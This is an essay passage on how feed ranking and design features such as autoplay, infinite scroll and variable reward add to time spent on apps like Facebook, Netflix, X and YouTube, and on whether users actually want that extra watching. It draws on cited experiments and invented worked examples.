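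In May, YouTube began testing a phone layout that moved the Subscriptions page from a button at the bottom of the screen to a swipeable tab at the top. YouTube hoped this would be more intuitive, according to Analytics Insight's *YouTube Tests Swipeable Home and Subscriptions Feed in New Mobile Redesign*. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Where's my Subscriptions tab?* that the layout reached users widely around the start of November. The buttons for Shorts and for uploading a video stayed at the bottom. One user complained of opening the camera about ten times in a day while trying to reach the Subscriptions page. The update also removed filters for unwatched videos, live streams and the day's uploads.

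We can't tell from complaints on Reddit what most users think, and some may like the swipe. The same redesign also lets users describe a topic or a mood in words and save the result as a custom feed, according to Sharma (2026), in *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed*. Ruth can now state what she wants more directly than by leaving a trail of clicks. But YouTube decides how many such feeds she can save (three, or eight if she pays for Premium), just as it decided where her subscriptions would go. It made the November change from its own servers, so she didn't have to agree to it or install anything.

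### Whose interests compete for a place on the screen

YouTube may have moved the button to get people to watch more recommended videos, but the layout alone can't prove it. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) describes an "inferential gap" between a platform's design choices and its objectives. Engagement is one of the fifteen objectives it lists that could draw a platform away from a benchmark of independent advice. The table applies nine of the paper's sixteen categories to one place on Ruth's screen, with invented examples.

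| Objective | What might fill the place | Who mainly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent advice | The clearest video on fixing taps | Ruth |
| Engagement and retention | Part one of a twelve-part series | The platform |
| Advertising inventory | A long video with room for four advertisements | The platform and advertisers |
| Sponsored recommendation | A video that a tap manufacturer has paid to promote | The manufacturer and the platform |
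| The platform's own offers | A film the platform rents out | The platform |
| Preference learning | A poetry reading, to see how Ruth responds | The platform, and perhaps Ruth later |
| Third-party persuasion | A political campaign's video | The campaign |
| Welfare and public interest | Advice on saving water in a drought | The public |
| Integrity and safety | Anything except a suspected scam | Users and the platform |

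These objectives often overlap. The clearest video on taps may also keep Ruth watching, and a poetry reading shown as a test may be the best thing she sees all week. When the objectives conflict, the platform decides which takes priority, and neither Ruth nor the people who make videos can easily see how it decided.

The video makers are in a weak position too. Franck and Peitz say a platform has "recommendation power" when it both steers what users choose and controls the visibility that businesses need to reach them. If YouTube lowers a plumber's videos in the ranking, the plumber can't simply take the audience elsewhere. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, limits some uses of this power, such as favouring the platform's own products. Franck and Peitz conclude that it doesn't regulate recommendation power as such.

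### A game in which the platform moves first

Economists would describe the relationship as a leader–follower game. The platform chooses a ranking rule, *r*. Ruth then chooses her best response to it, *a\*(r)*, which might be to watch, skip or leave. The platform can predict her response fairly well, so it picks the rule that gives it the highest value once she has responded:

platform's choice = the rule *r* that maximises V(*r*, *a\*(r)*)

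Here V is the value to the platform. Suppose the platform could follow any of three rules, and leaving is worth 3 points to Ruth, who would read a book instead, and nothing to the platform. The numbers are invented.

| Ranking rule | Value to Ruth if she stays | Value to the platform if she stays | Ruth's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few good videos, then a stopping point | 10 | 6 | Stays |
| An endless feed, mostly good | 4 | 9 | Stays |
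| An endless feed full of advertisements | 1 | 12 | Leaves |

The platform would like the third rule best, but Ruth would leave and it would get nothing, so it chooses the second. Ruth gets 4 points, slightly more than from her book but much less than the 10 she could have had under the first rule. Her staying shows that the feed beats her next best option, but not that she would have chosen it over another feed the platform could have offered.

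Besides staying or leaving, Ruth can influence what the system recommends, because it learns from her behaviour. Suppose she would get 2 points of enjoyment from a celebrity quiz tonight but expects that watching it would fill her feed with quizzes for a week and reduce her enjoyment by 5 points. She skips it, and the system wrongly infers that she doesn't like quizzes.

People do change their behaviour to shape what a recommender shows them later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a music player that tested whether listeners would do this. Nearly half of the participants said they did so in everyday life, and some said they ignored content they liked. Earlier evidence, including *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023), had come mainly from surveys.

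By contrast, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects users mostly to pick whatever they like best at the time. Both could be right, since someone who occasionally skips a quiz on purpose may choose hundreds of other videos without thinking about the algorithm. But even occasional strategic choices weaken the case for treating behaviour as a revealed preference, because users may skip a video they like to avoid seeing similar ones every day.

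Users can also act together. According to *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), some people believe that algorithms suppress posts by marginalised users, and they try to counteract this by changing how they interact with posts. But they are guessing at the rules, and the platform can change the rules once it notices. X, for example, already has a rule that makes it harder for groups to bury a post. Ruth may spend weeks training her feed and then lose the benefit when the platform changes the algorithm's weights.

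### The case for the platforms

YouTube says the main job of its recommendations is to help people find videos that they want to watch and that will give them value. This help is useful when there are billions of videos to choose from. Even Burr and colleagues, who worry about these systems, say that people with limited time gain a lot when software removes the worst options. Somebody has to choose an order, and Ruth and all the other users could not easily set the rules together. A company that chose badly enough would lose its audience.

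In the game, competition could help Ruth. If a rival app offered her a feed worth 6 points, she would leave the endless feed, which is worth only 4, unless the platform switched to the rule that gives her 10. Meta faces serious rivals, which is partly why the US government's monopoly case against it failed. But competition protects users only if some rival offers a better feed. Rivals that also make their money from advertising have the same reason to prefer endless feeds, and they may compete by making theirs harder to put down. Ruth would also have to leave her subscriptions and viewing history behind if she moved to a rival.

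A different defence is that critics overrate the influence. White (2024) argues in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* that apps don't "hijack" people's attention in a way they can't resist, because psychologists have found that attention depends on past rewards, motivation and mood as well as on bright colours and sudden noises. White adds that most targeted advertisements fail. Susser and Grimaldi cite an experiment that reached more than 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to psychological traits were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones. Even so, fewer than 1% of the people who saw them bought anything.

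White argues persuasively against the claim that apps control people, but the evidence from advertising applies poorly to feeds. Buying something costs money, whereas Ruth gives up nothing she notices at the time when she watches one more video, and with autoplay she doesn't have to choose it. A platform also doesn't need to control anyone to profit. In the earlier example of an app with a million users, revenue rose by a fifth when each user spent six more minutes a day on it.

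White does not think the influence is harmless either. On White's account, it gradually shapes what people value until they are more inclined to pay attention to what the platform wants them to see. If that is right, the freedom to leave protects people less than it seems to, because people whose values have shifted this way have less reason to leave.

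## How much watching do ranking and interface design add?

Suppose Ruth spent 50 minutes on a video app last night. To find out how many of those minutes the app's design added, we would need to know how long she would have stayed that same night with a different design, which we can't observe. Researchers instead assign people to groups at random, change one part of the design for one group, and compare how long the groups stay.

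time added by a feature = average time with the feature − average time without it

Because chance decides who gets the feature, the groups should be similar in age, mood and spare time. With enough people, a clear difference between their averages must come from the feature.

### A feed without ranking

The best-known experiment of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some of their roughly 40,000 volunteers a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual algorithm. The chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about 20% and on Instagram by about 11%.

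Volunteers who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time there than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). A news story, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), put the fall at around half, possibly because 37 is about half of 73, but both percentages are amounts above the average.

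Ranking added about 26% to the time the volunteers would have spent on a chronological Facebook (1.73 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 1.26). That is a lot for one product change. By comparison, removing every advertisement added only 7%. Without ranking, the volunteers still spent nearly four-fifths as much time on Facebook.

The experiment took place on Facebook in 2020, before it had Reels. People now spend much of their time there watching strangers' videos, which a chronological feed of friends and followed accounts would remove, so the effect could well be larger today. An experiment on X, published in 2026, also moved people between ranked and chronological feeds. Its results for engagement were mixed, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

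### Small changes to a ranked feed

Platforms usually choose between a new version of their recommendation algorithm and the previous one, and the difference in viewing time is much smaller than between using an algorithm and using none.

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months from September 2024. The rankings were meant to reduce political hostility, not viewing. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that reordered, removed or added posts before they reached the screen. One ranking favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible sources. Averaged over all five rankings, daily active time fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X.

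The extension worked only on desktop computers, so these figures leave out everything people did in the phone apps. It also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If X adopted such a ranking for all its users, people would start to write different posts, and nobody knows how that would affect viewing time.

Netflix measures improvements to its recommender with a holdback test, in which some subscribers keep an old version while the rest get each improvement as it comes out. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, by Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, reports a test with 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37%, or 11 seconds a day for someone who watches 50 minutes a day. Such a small gain is still worthwhile for the company because the same percentage of the 97 billion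 hours that people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026 would be about 360 million hours.

The extra viewing came mainly from better matches. The older version tended to recommend the biggest hits when it couldn't predict well what someone would like, and the newer one replaced some of those with moderately popular titles that suited the person better. Subscribers played 1.2% more different titles and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share they gave a thumbs-up. Aridor and colleagues suggest that subscribers were also starting some less suitable programmes that they would otherwise have skipped.

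Two months of improvements are a poor guide to what the whole recommender adds. About 80% of viewing hours on Netflix come from recommendations, but viewing wouldn't necessarily fall by 80% without them, since people could search for a programme or settle for another one. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate, based on an economic model rather than an experiment, that going back to the ranking methods of ten years ago would cut the number of days on which people watch anything by 4%. The 2025 improvements raised that number by 0.21% in two months. At that pace, Netflix would have gained the whole 4% in a little over three years rather than ten. Either early 2025 was unusually productive, or successive gains don't add up, or one of the estimates is wrong.

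All these experiments changed a home page or a main feed. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a test of the suggestions that appear while a video is playing. Thirty students used a purpose-built video site for four days. The site suggested similar videos on two days and more varied ones on the other two. The results were consistent with the suggestions influencing whether viewers went on to another video. But each student had to use the site for at least 20 minutes a day, so the test can't show how long people would stay by choice.

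### Removing the places to stop

Several common app features remove what psychologists call stopping cues, which are moments that prompt people to consider doing something else. Examples include the last page of a newspaper, the closing credits of a television episode, and the button for page two that many websites used to have at the bottom.

On Netflix, autoplay gives the viewer five seconds to stop the next episode. Infinite scroll keeps loading more posts before the user can reach the bottom of the feed. Notifications give people who have left a reason to come back. With pull-to-refresh, the user drags the top of the feed down, lets go, and waits a moment for new posts, so even someone who has just seen everything can quickly check again. The European Commission objected to several such features in preliminary findings against TikTok, according to Negreiro and Anaç, and then against Meta,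 according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

A tiny change at each stopping point could matter. Suppose that after every video Ruth has the same chance, *p*, of watching another.

average number of videos per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 98%, she watches 50 videos on average. If a smoother interface raises it to 98.5%, she watches about 67. At 20 seconds each, her visit grows from 17 minutes to 22. She wouldn't notice a change of half a percentage point in her own behaviour, yet it lengthens her visit by a third. Real viewers get tired or have to leave, so their chance of carrying on doesn't stay constant, but a small increase in it still has a large effect as long as they face the choice many times.

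*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports a direct test of autoplay, run in the summer of 2023 with 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week. Half, chosen at random, switched autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, and the other half left it on. The participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, and the researchers compared each group's viewing with what it had watched over the previous six months.

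Switching autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day relative to the group that kept it. Sessions became 17.6 minutes shorter, and pauses between programmes grew by 24 seconds. The time between sessions didn't clearly change, so people stopped sooner but came back about as often. Having to start each episode by hand can act as a stopping cue. One participant said that having to reach for the remote three times made it obvious that this was the third episode.

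Twenty-one minutes is a large difference for people who had been averaging about 50 minutes a day, and the true effect may be smaller. With 38 people in each group, a few who happened to start a long series could shift the average. Netflix also records what plays whether or not anyone is watching. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, and for them autoplay may add hours of video that play while they sleep. The figure for session length is also affected by how the researchers defined a session. They counted a gap of ten minutes or more as the end of one, so a viewer without autoplay who took a break that long between episodes could turn one long session into two short ones, though the daily total would stay the same.

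The result doesn't carry over easily to TikTok, where the viewer usually has to swipe to get to the next video. It also doesn't test infinite scroll, whose effect *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* leaves to further research. A good test would keep the posts and their order the same and give half the users a "show more" button after every twenty posts. To test notifications, researchers could turn them off for half the users for a few weeks. They would have to count visits as well as minutes, since people might open the app less often but stay longer each time.

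### Why comparisons of screen time mislead

The autoplay experiment also shows how easily a study without a comparison group can go wrong. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the test, probably because taking part in a study about Netflix made people think about Netflix, but it rose less in the group without autoplay. Someone who compared viewing before and after only for the people who switched autoplay off would have concluded that switching it off makes people watch more.

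Surveys that compare different people have a similar weakness. Suppose people who keep autoplay on watch 70 minutes a day, and people who have turned it off watch 40. Autoplay may not account for the whole 30-minute difference, because people who turn it off may be the kind who don't watch much anyway. If they would have watched 45 minutes a day with autoplay on, then autoplay adds only five minutes for them.

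Heavy use can also lead to more notifications. An app has more to notify Ruth about if she already uses it a lot, so heavy users would get more notifications even if notifications had no effect. Loneliness or a spell of unemployment might give someone both long evenings and a taste for short videos. Comparing apps is no easier, because TikTok differs from a chronological feed in its ranking, scrolling, videos and users all at once. Even a survey of a million people, which would measure the 30-minute gap very precisely, wouldn't show what caused it.

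### Is a feed like a slot machine?

A popular explanation for why people spend long evenings on an app is that feeds work like slot machines. Natasha Schüll, who studies media and culture at New York University, makes the comparison in Euronews' *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (2026), pointing to unpredictable rewards and rapid feedback. According to DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, the reward may be a like on something the user posted or an interesting video after some scrolling, and the user doesn't know when or whether it will come.

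Psychologists call this variable reward. A café loyalty card that gives a free coffee after every ten purchases offers a fixed reward. A machine that gives a free coffee at random, one time in ten, gives away as much coffee on average, but the customer can't predict when the free one will come.

The laboratory evidence is solid. In the middle of the twentieth century, B. F. Skinner and other psychologists trained pigeons and rats to peck a disc or press a lever for food. Animals that got food after a fixed number of pecks or presses tended to pause after each reward. Those that got it after an unpredictable number worked fast and steadily. When the food stopped, animals that had been rewarded only occasionally kept going longer than those that had got food every time, presumably because they were used to going unrewarded.

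Later brain research suggests why surprise matters. Some of the cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning and motivation, respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If Ruth expects 2 points of enjoyment from a swipe and gets 10, the error is +8, and she becomes more inclined to swipe again. If she expects 10 and gets 10, the error is zero and she learns nothing.

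Part of this fits a feed well. In 2023, TikTok users engaged with only about one recommended video in twenty. If good videos arrived at random at that rate, Ruth would have a 36% chance of seeing twenty videos in a row without a good one (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). She could therefore learn almost nothing about the next video from a dull run, and she would have no obvious moment to give up.

But unlike a slot machine, a recommender system learns what its user likes. It is designed to show good videos more often, which is different from making them unpredictable. Guess and colleagues found that people spent less time on a chronological feed, which mixes good posts with dull ones without predicting which are which. If unpredictability were mainly what kept people scrolling, that feed should have held them very well. In Netflix's holdback test, viewing rose when the matches improved. Both results can be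 explained by people staying longer when they get more of what interests them. They don't rule out the slot-machine explanation, since a ranked feed could be both better and more surprising.

Research on short-video apps has trouble separating the effects of ranking and interface design. Researchers at the University of Bayreuth reviewed 42 studies with nearly 30,000 participants, most of them adolescents and young adults, DW reported. They identified personalisation, the unpredictability of infinite scroll and the novelty of switching quickly between videos as typical of these apps. Researchers can't tell how much each feature adds by studying an app that has all three. To isolate unpredictability, they could give two groups the same forty videos, ten of them good, and put the good ones in every fourth place for one group and in random places for the other. The quality of the videos would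 be identical, so if the random group watched longer, that would be evidence of a slot-machine effect.

Christian Montag, a cognitive scientist at the University of Macau, told Euronews that people who get a like want to feel good again and so post something else. That may explain why some people keep posting, but it explains much less about why Ruth, who posts nothing, spends her evening watching.

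### From extra minutes to addiction

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published *Addictive online design*, a review of this field, on 11 November 2026. Its summary takes it as given that common design features are effective at holding attention. It is more tentative about harm, describing problematic use only as something that "might result". According to the summary, the review explains the psychological mechanisms behind these features and covers "gaps and points of debate".

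The experiments support that division. Ranking lengthens visits, and autoplay very probably does too. Variable reward plausibly contributes on real feeds, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. The open dispute is over whether any of these features causes addiction, which is a much harder question.

A day after the review came out, ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, criticised the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that would cover addictive design. Patrick Grady, ITIF's head of European technology policy, said that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. He also argued that if an addictive feature is one that leads to "excessive" use, books and television might count as addictive.

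ITIF is right that extra viewing, such as 21 more minutes of Netflix, doesn't amount to a disorder, and none of the time-use experiments diagnosed anyone. But a government might have reasons to regulate a feature just because it adds viewing, even if it doesn't cause addiction. The comparison with books is also weaker than it looks. Gripping novels and series both hold people through their content, whereas the autoplay experiment changed only what happened when an episode ended. Wiesboeck and Wang's (2026) classification of platforms' addictive risks could help researchers decide which features to test in this way next.

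### Small averages and heavy users

If a feature did cause something like addiction, it would probably do so in a minority of users, and the effect could easily be too small to notice in an average across all users. Suppose an app has the following users (the numbers are invented).

| | Share of users | Minutes a day without the feature | Minutes added by the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 90% | 30 | 0 |
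| Heavy users | 10% | 180 | 40 |
| Average | | 45 | 4 |

A study that reported only the table's average, four extra minutes a day, might call the effect small. But most users in the table watch no extra minutes, and one in ten watches an extra 40. Netflix's 0.37% increase could in principle hide a similar pattern. If it all came from 1% of subscribers, each of them would be watching extra time equal to 37% of the average subscriber's viewing. Nothing in the test suggests that the increase was so concentrated, but the average can't rule it out.

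The samples may also overstate the effect on an ordinary user, because Guess and colleagues' volunteers were heavier Facebook users than most and the autoplay experiment left out people who seldom watched Netflix.

Reporting results separately for light and heavy users would help, as long as researchers sort people by how much they watched before the experiment. If they sort by viewing during the experiment, the feature may move people from one group to the other. In the table, someone who goes from 170 minutes a day to 210 would count as a heavy user only because of the feature, so the comparison would no longer be between similar people.

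## Do people want the extra watching?

Switching off autoplay cut people's Netflix viewing by about 21 minutes a day. Whether that left them better off depends on whether they had wanted those minutes. Platforms usually assume revealed preference, meaning that if someone watches a fourth video, they must prefer it to stopping.

There are good reasons to assume that people want what they watch. They give up time to watch something but give up nothing when they answer a survey, and people who say they want documentaries often watch something else. But *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach.

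Even a deliberate action doesn't show why someone took it. Young people who took part in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* described engaging with posts out of curiosity, worry or disagreement, or to support someone, and then getting more posts of the same kind. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a Meta survey that asked people how well a video matched their interests. It reports that Meta's earlier rules of thumb for identifying a person's true interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the matches they identified were wrong.

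### A user with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues model the crisps example mathematically. They assume a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item hooks the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay or leave.

The model needs four quantities:

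- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side, while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

So a user starts a visit by watching items that the reflective side wants. Once that side has had enough, the user keeps watching until an item fails to hook the impulsive side.

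average session length = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

average net value to the user = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Suppose each video is worth 1.5 points to Ruth while she still wants more, and reading her book for the same time is worth 1 point. With *q* at 0.9, she wants ten videos on average, which leave her 5 points better off than if she had read instead. Every video after that is worth nothing to her, so she loses the 1 point she would have got from the book. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

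| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Net value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 if she came | −4, so she stays away |

Ruth's sessions grow from 10 videos to 14, while their value to her falls from 5 points to 1. To the platform, the longer sessions look like steady success until she leaves. At a moreishness of about 0.83, she would watch 15 videos and gain nothing. Beyond that, she can see on reflection that a visit isn't worth it, and she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

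The platform could also have got Ruth to watch 14 videos by making them more rewarding. If *q* rose to about 0.93 and moreishness stayed at zero, she would want all 14 and gain 7 points. That session is as long as the one in the fourth row of the table, so the platform can't tell from session length alone whether it has made her evening better or worse.

More tempting videos can also be better for Ruth. A funny opening, for example, may keep her watching and also be something she is glad to have seen. If raising moreishness from 0 to 0.5 also raised the value of each video from 1.5 points to 2, she would gain 10 points from the videos she wanted and lose 1 on the extra one, leaving her with 9 points instead of 5.

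The model treats the reflective side's wishes as Ruth's real ones by assumption. Someone who plans to read every evening but happily watches cooking videos instead might be wrong about what she enjoys. The model also assumes that Ruth knows how far she is likely to overrun, so she never opens an app that will leave her worse off on average. If real people underestimate their overruns, they could keep returning to apps that leave them worse off.

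### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter (now X) ranked tweets differently from how users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers separately fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

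Users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher than tweets from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked at random from the algorithm's choices would be rated higher than one from the chronological feed about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, users rated the chronological ones higher by 0.18 standard deviations, so the chronological tweet would be rated higher about 55 times in 100. The political tweets that the algorithm chose were also much angrier.

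Ranking had a far larger effect on use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. These users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than people with the ranked feed. Ranking therefore led people to read many more tweets, but they wanted these hardly more than the ones they would have seen without it.

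Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. Each person had rated roughly 20 tweets, which the researchers scored 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", keeping the ten with the highest scores. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as Twitter's feed had.

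So following people's considered wishes has drawbacks too, at least for anyone who hopes a feed will introduce people to their opponents. The experiment may exaggerate this drawback, because 20 tweets is a tiny pool and half of them came from the engagement algorithm. With thousands to choose from, a system might find civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more likely to be Democrats.

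### The replies people write to things they dislike

The study of X that Stanford HAI described in August 2026 used a broader idea of what people want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in September and October 2024 about 19 values from a standard psychological list, including caring, tradition and personal security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each user followed, and the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed.

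The researchers compared the order in which people ranked their own values with the order in which the algorithm favoured them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The posts of followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, at 0.30, but the algorithm's selection from those posts went slightly against them, at −0.15. This second figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, it was again clearly negative for Democrats, at −0.20, and just above zero for Republicans.

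Their explanation starts with replies. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Ruth mostly likes posts about kindness but argues with posts about punishment, a system with those weights could learn mainly from the arguments.

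Stanford HAI states this more strongly, reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts show the opposite. The evidence on replies is also thin, because it comes from 961 actions by 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. People's values also don't always match what they want to see in a feed. Someone who cares about kindness may want to read about cruelty to do something about it, and some people enjoy an argument.

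X has changed its formula since then. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had been bringing people more rage bait, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that in July 2026 X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", which cut rage bait to about a tenth of its previous level. The August code gives those replies a weight of 20 and others a weight of 5, so the boost may have added 15 to the weight instead of multiplying it by 15. X hasn't published the measurements behind Bier's claim. If his claim is right, X removed most of the rage bait by changing one weight, which suggests that users had never particularly wanted it.

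### Paying people to use their phones less

We can't tell from ratings of single posts whether Ruth wanted to spend another hour reading them. She might get more out of reading more posts of the same quality, or she might like every post and still wish she had gone to bed. In a 2020 experiment, published as *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether people want to spend as much time on social media as they do.

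About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The researchers offered some of them, chosen at random, $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. They also offered some participants, again chosen at random, a tool for setting their own daily limits on each app.

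The bonus was a test of habit. Almost anyone will cut down while being paid to, so the test depends on what people did after the payments ended. People with the bonus used the apps 56 minutes a day less while it lasted, 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made people want to use them less, as we would expect if heavy use is partly a habit.

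The limits were a test of self-control. Nobody paid people to set them, and someone who always uses an app exactly as much as they want has no reason to restrict their use tomorrow. Yet over 12 weeks, people who could set limits used the apps 22 minutes a day less, or about 16%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that whatever people do is what they want, and it suggests that some people wanted help resisting the apps.

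Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model of habit and temptation to these results and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems. For someone who spends 150 minutes a day on the apps, that would mean about 46 minutes of unwanted use. The 31% is larger than the reduction from the limits because, in the model, people underestimate their self-control problems and so set limits that are too loose. This estimate therefore depends on the model, while the 22-minute reduction was measured directly in the experiment.

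The 31% figure also doesn't measure how much unwanted use comes from recommendation algorithms. It covers web browsing and messages from friends as well as ranked feeds, and it comes from the first months of the pandemic, when many people were stuck at home. The unwanted share of the time that ranking adds could be far higher than 31% if ranking mostly extends long sessions, or lower if it mostly helps people find things they like. Nobody has yet tested this by offering people limits under both a ranked and a chronological feed and comparing how strict they make them.

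### What people would pay, and what they would pay to get rid of

These services look better when users are asked to put a price on them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists asked American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to leave for four weeks. The median was about $100, a large sum for a free service. But the users whom the researchers then paid to leave reported being slightly happier, and afterwards they asked for less money to stay away longer. The first price seems to have partly reflected habit, or a mistaken idea of what life without Facebook would be like.

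People might also demand a high price to leave a service without being glad that it exists. Suppose using an app is worth 3 points to Ruth while all her friends are on it. If she alone leaves, she misses the jokes and the invitations and gets 0. If nobody had the app, they would make other arrangements and she would get 5. So she keeps using it and would demand a good price to leave, even though she would prefer that it didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap.

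*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) reports a study of more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked students to consider a deactivation covering most of the students at their university, themselves included, and to say how much they would want to be paid for it or would pay to make it happen. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that their answers could have real consequences.

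On average, users wanted $59 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram if they were quitting on their own. They would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to quit TikTok, and $10 for everyone to quit Instagram. Once the fear of missing out is removed, the average student would rather have neither app, although the first pair of figures alone would suggest that both make students much better off.

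The second pair of figures is harder to trust. Students know roughly what a month without TikTok would be like for them, but they have to imagine a campus without it, and they may picture long conversations in the dining hall when people would move to YouTube instead. Some may also have answered based on their disapproval of TikTok rather than on whether they themselves would be better off. The finding also concerns whether an app exists, not how it ranks videos. A student could be caught in a collective trap on an app with a chronological feed, so changing the ranking wouldn't free them from it.

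### Asking users instead

If behaviour is a poor guide, a platform could survey its users more often, but surveys have faults too. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with people from eight platforms past and present, report that answers change a good deal with the wording. For example, "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get quite different responses. People also give mostly fours and fives on a five-point scale. YouTube once tried to spread the answers out by offering "not good" followed by four grades of praise, the highest being "absolutely outstanding".

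A company can also choose a question that will produce the answer it needs. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask users what was "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been a worthy purpose, but it differs from finding out what users want and acting on it.

How much people get to say also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted and built feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. Among others who stated their wishes through a more structured manual method, the split was 33% to 28%, too close to show a clear preference. A short form may therefore miss things that come out in conversation, and even after an interview a sizeable minority preferred the baseline. *Understanding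 the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young American adults arrange news feeds for imagined people, and found ranking by stated preference a promising complement to ranking by engagement, though it is easier to choose high-minded content for an imagined person than for oneself after a day's work.

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they already used surveys about individual items. Like YouTube, several predict the answers they don't get. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation in the answers. Platforms still ranked items mainly by engagement, partly because they have much more data on it.

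### Does it pay to give people what they say they want?

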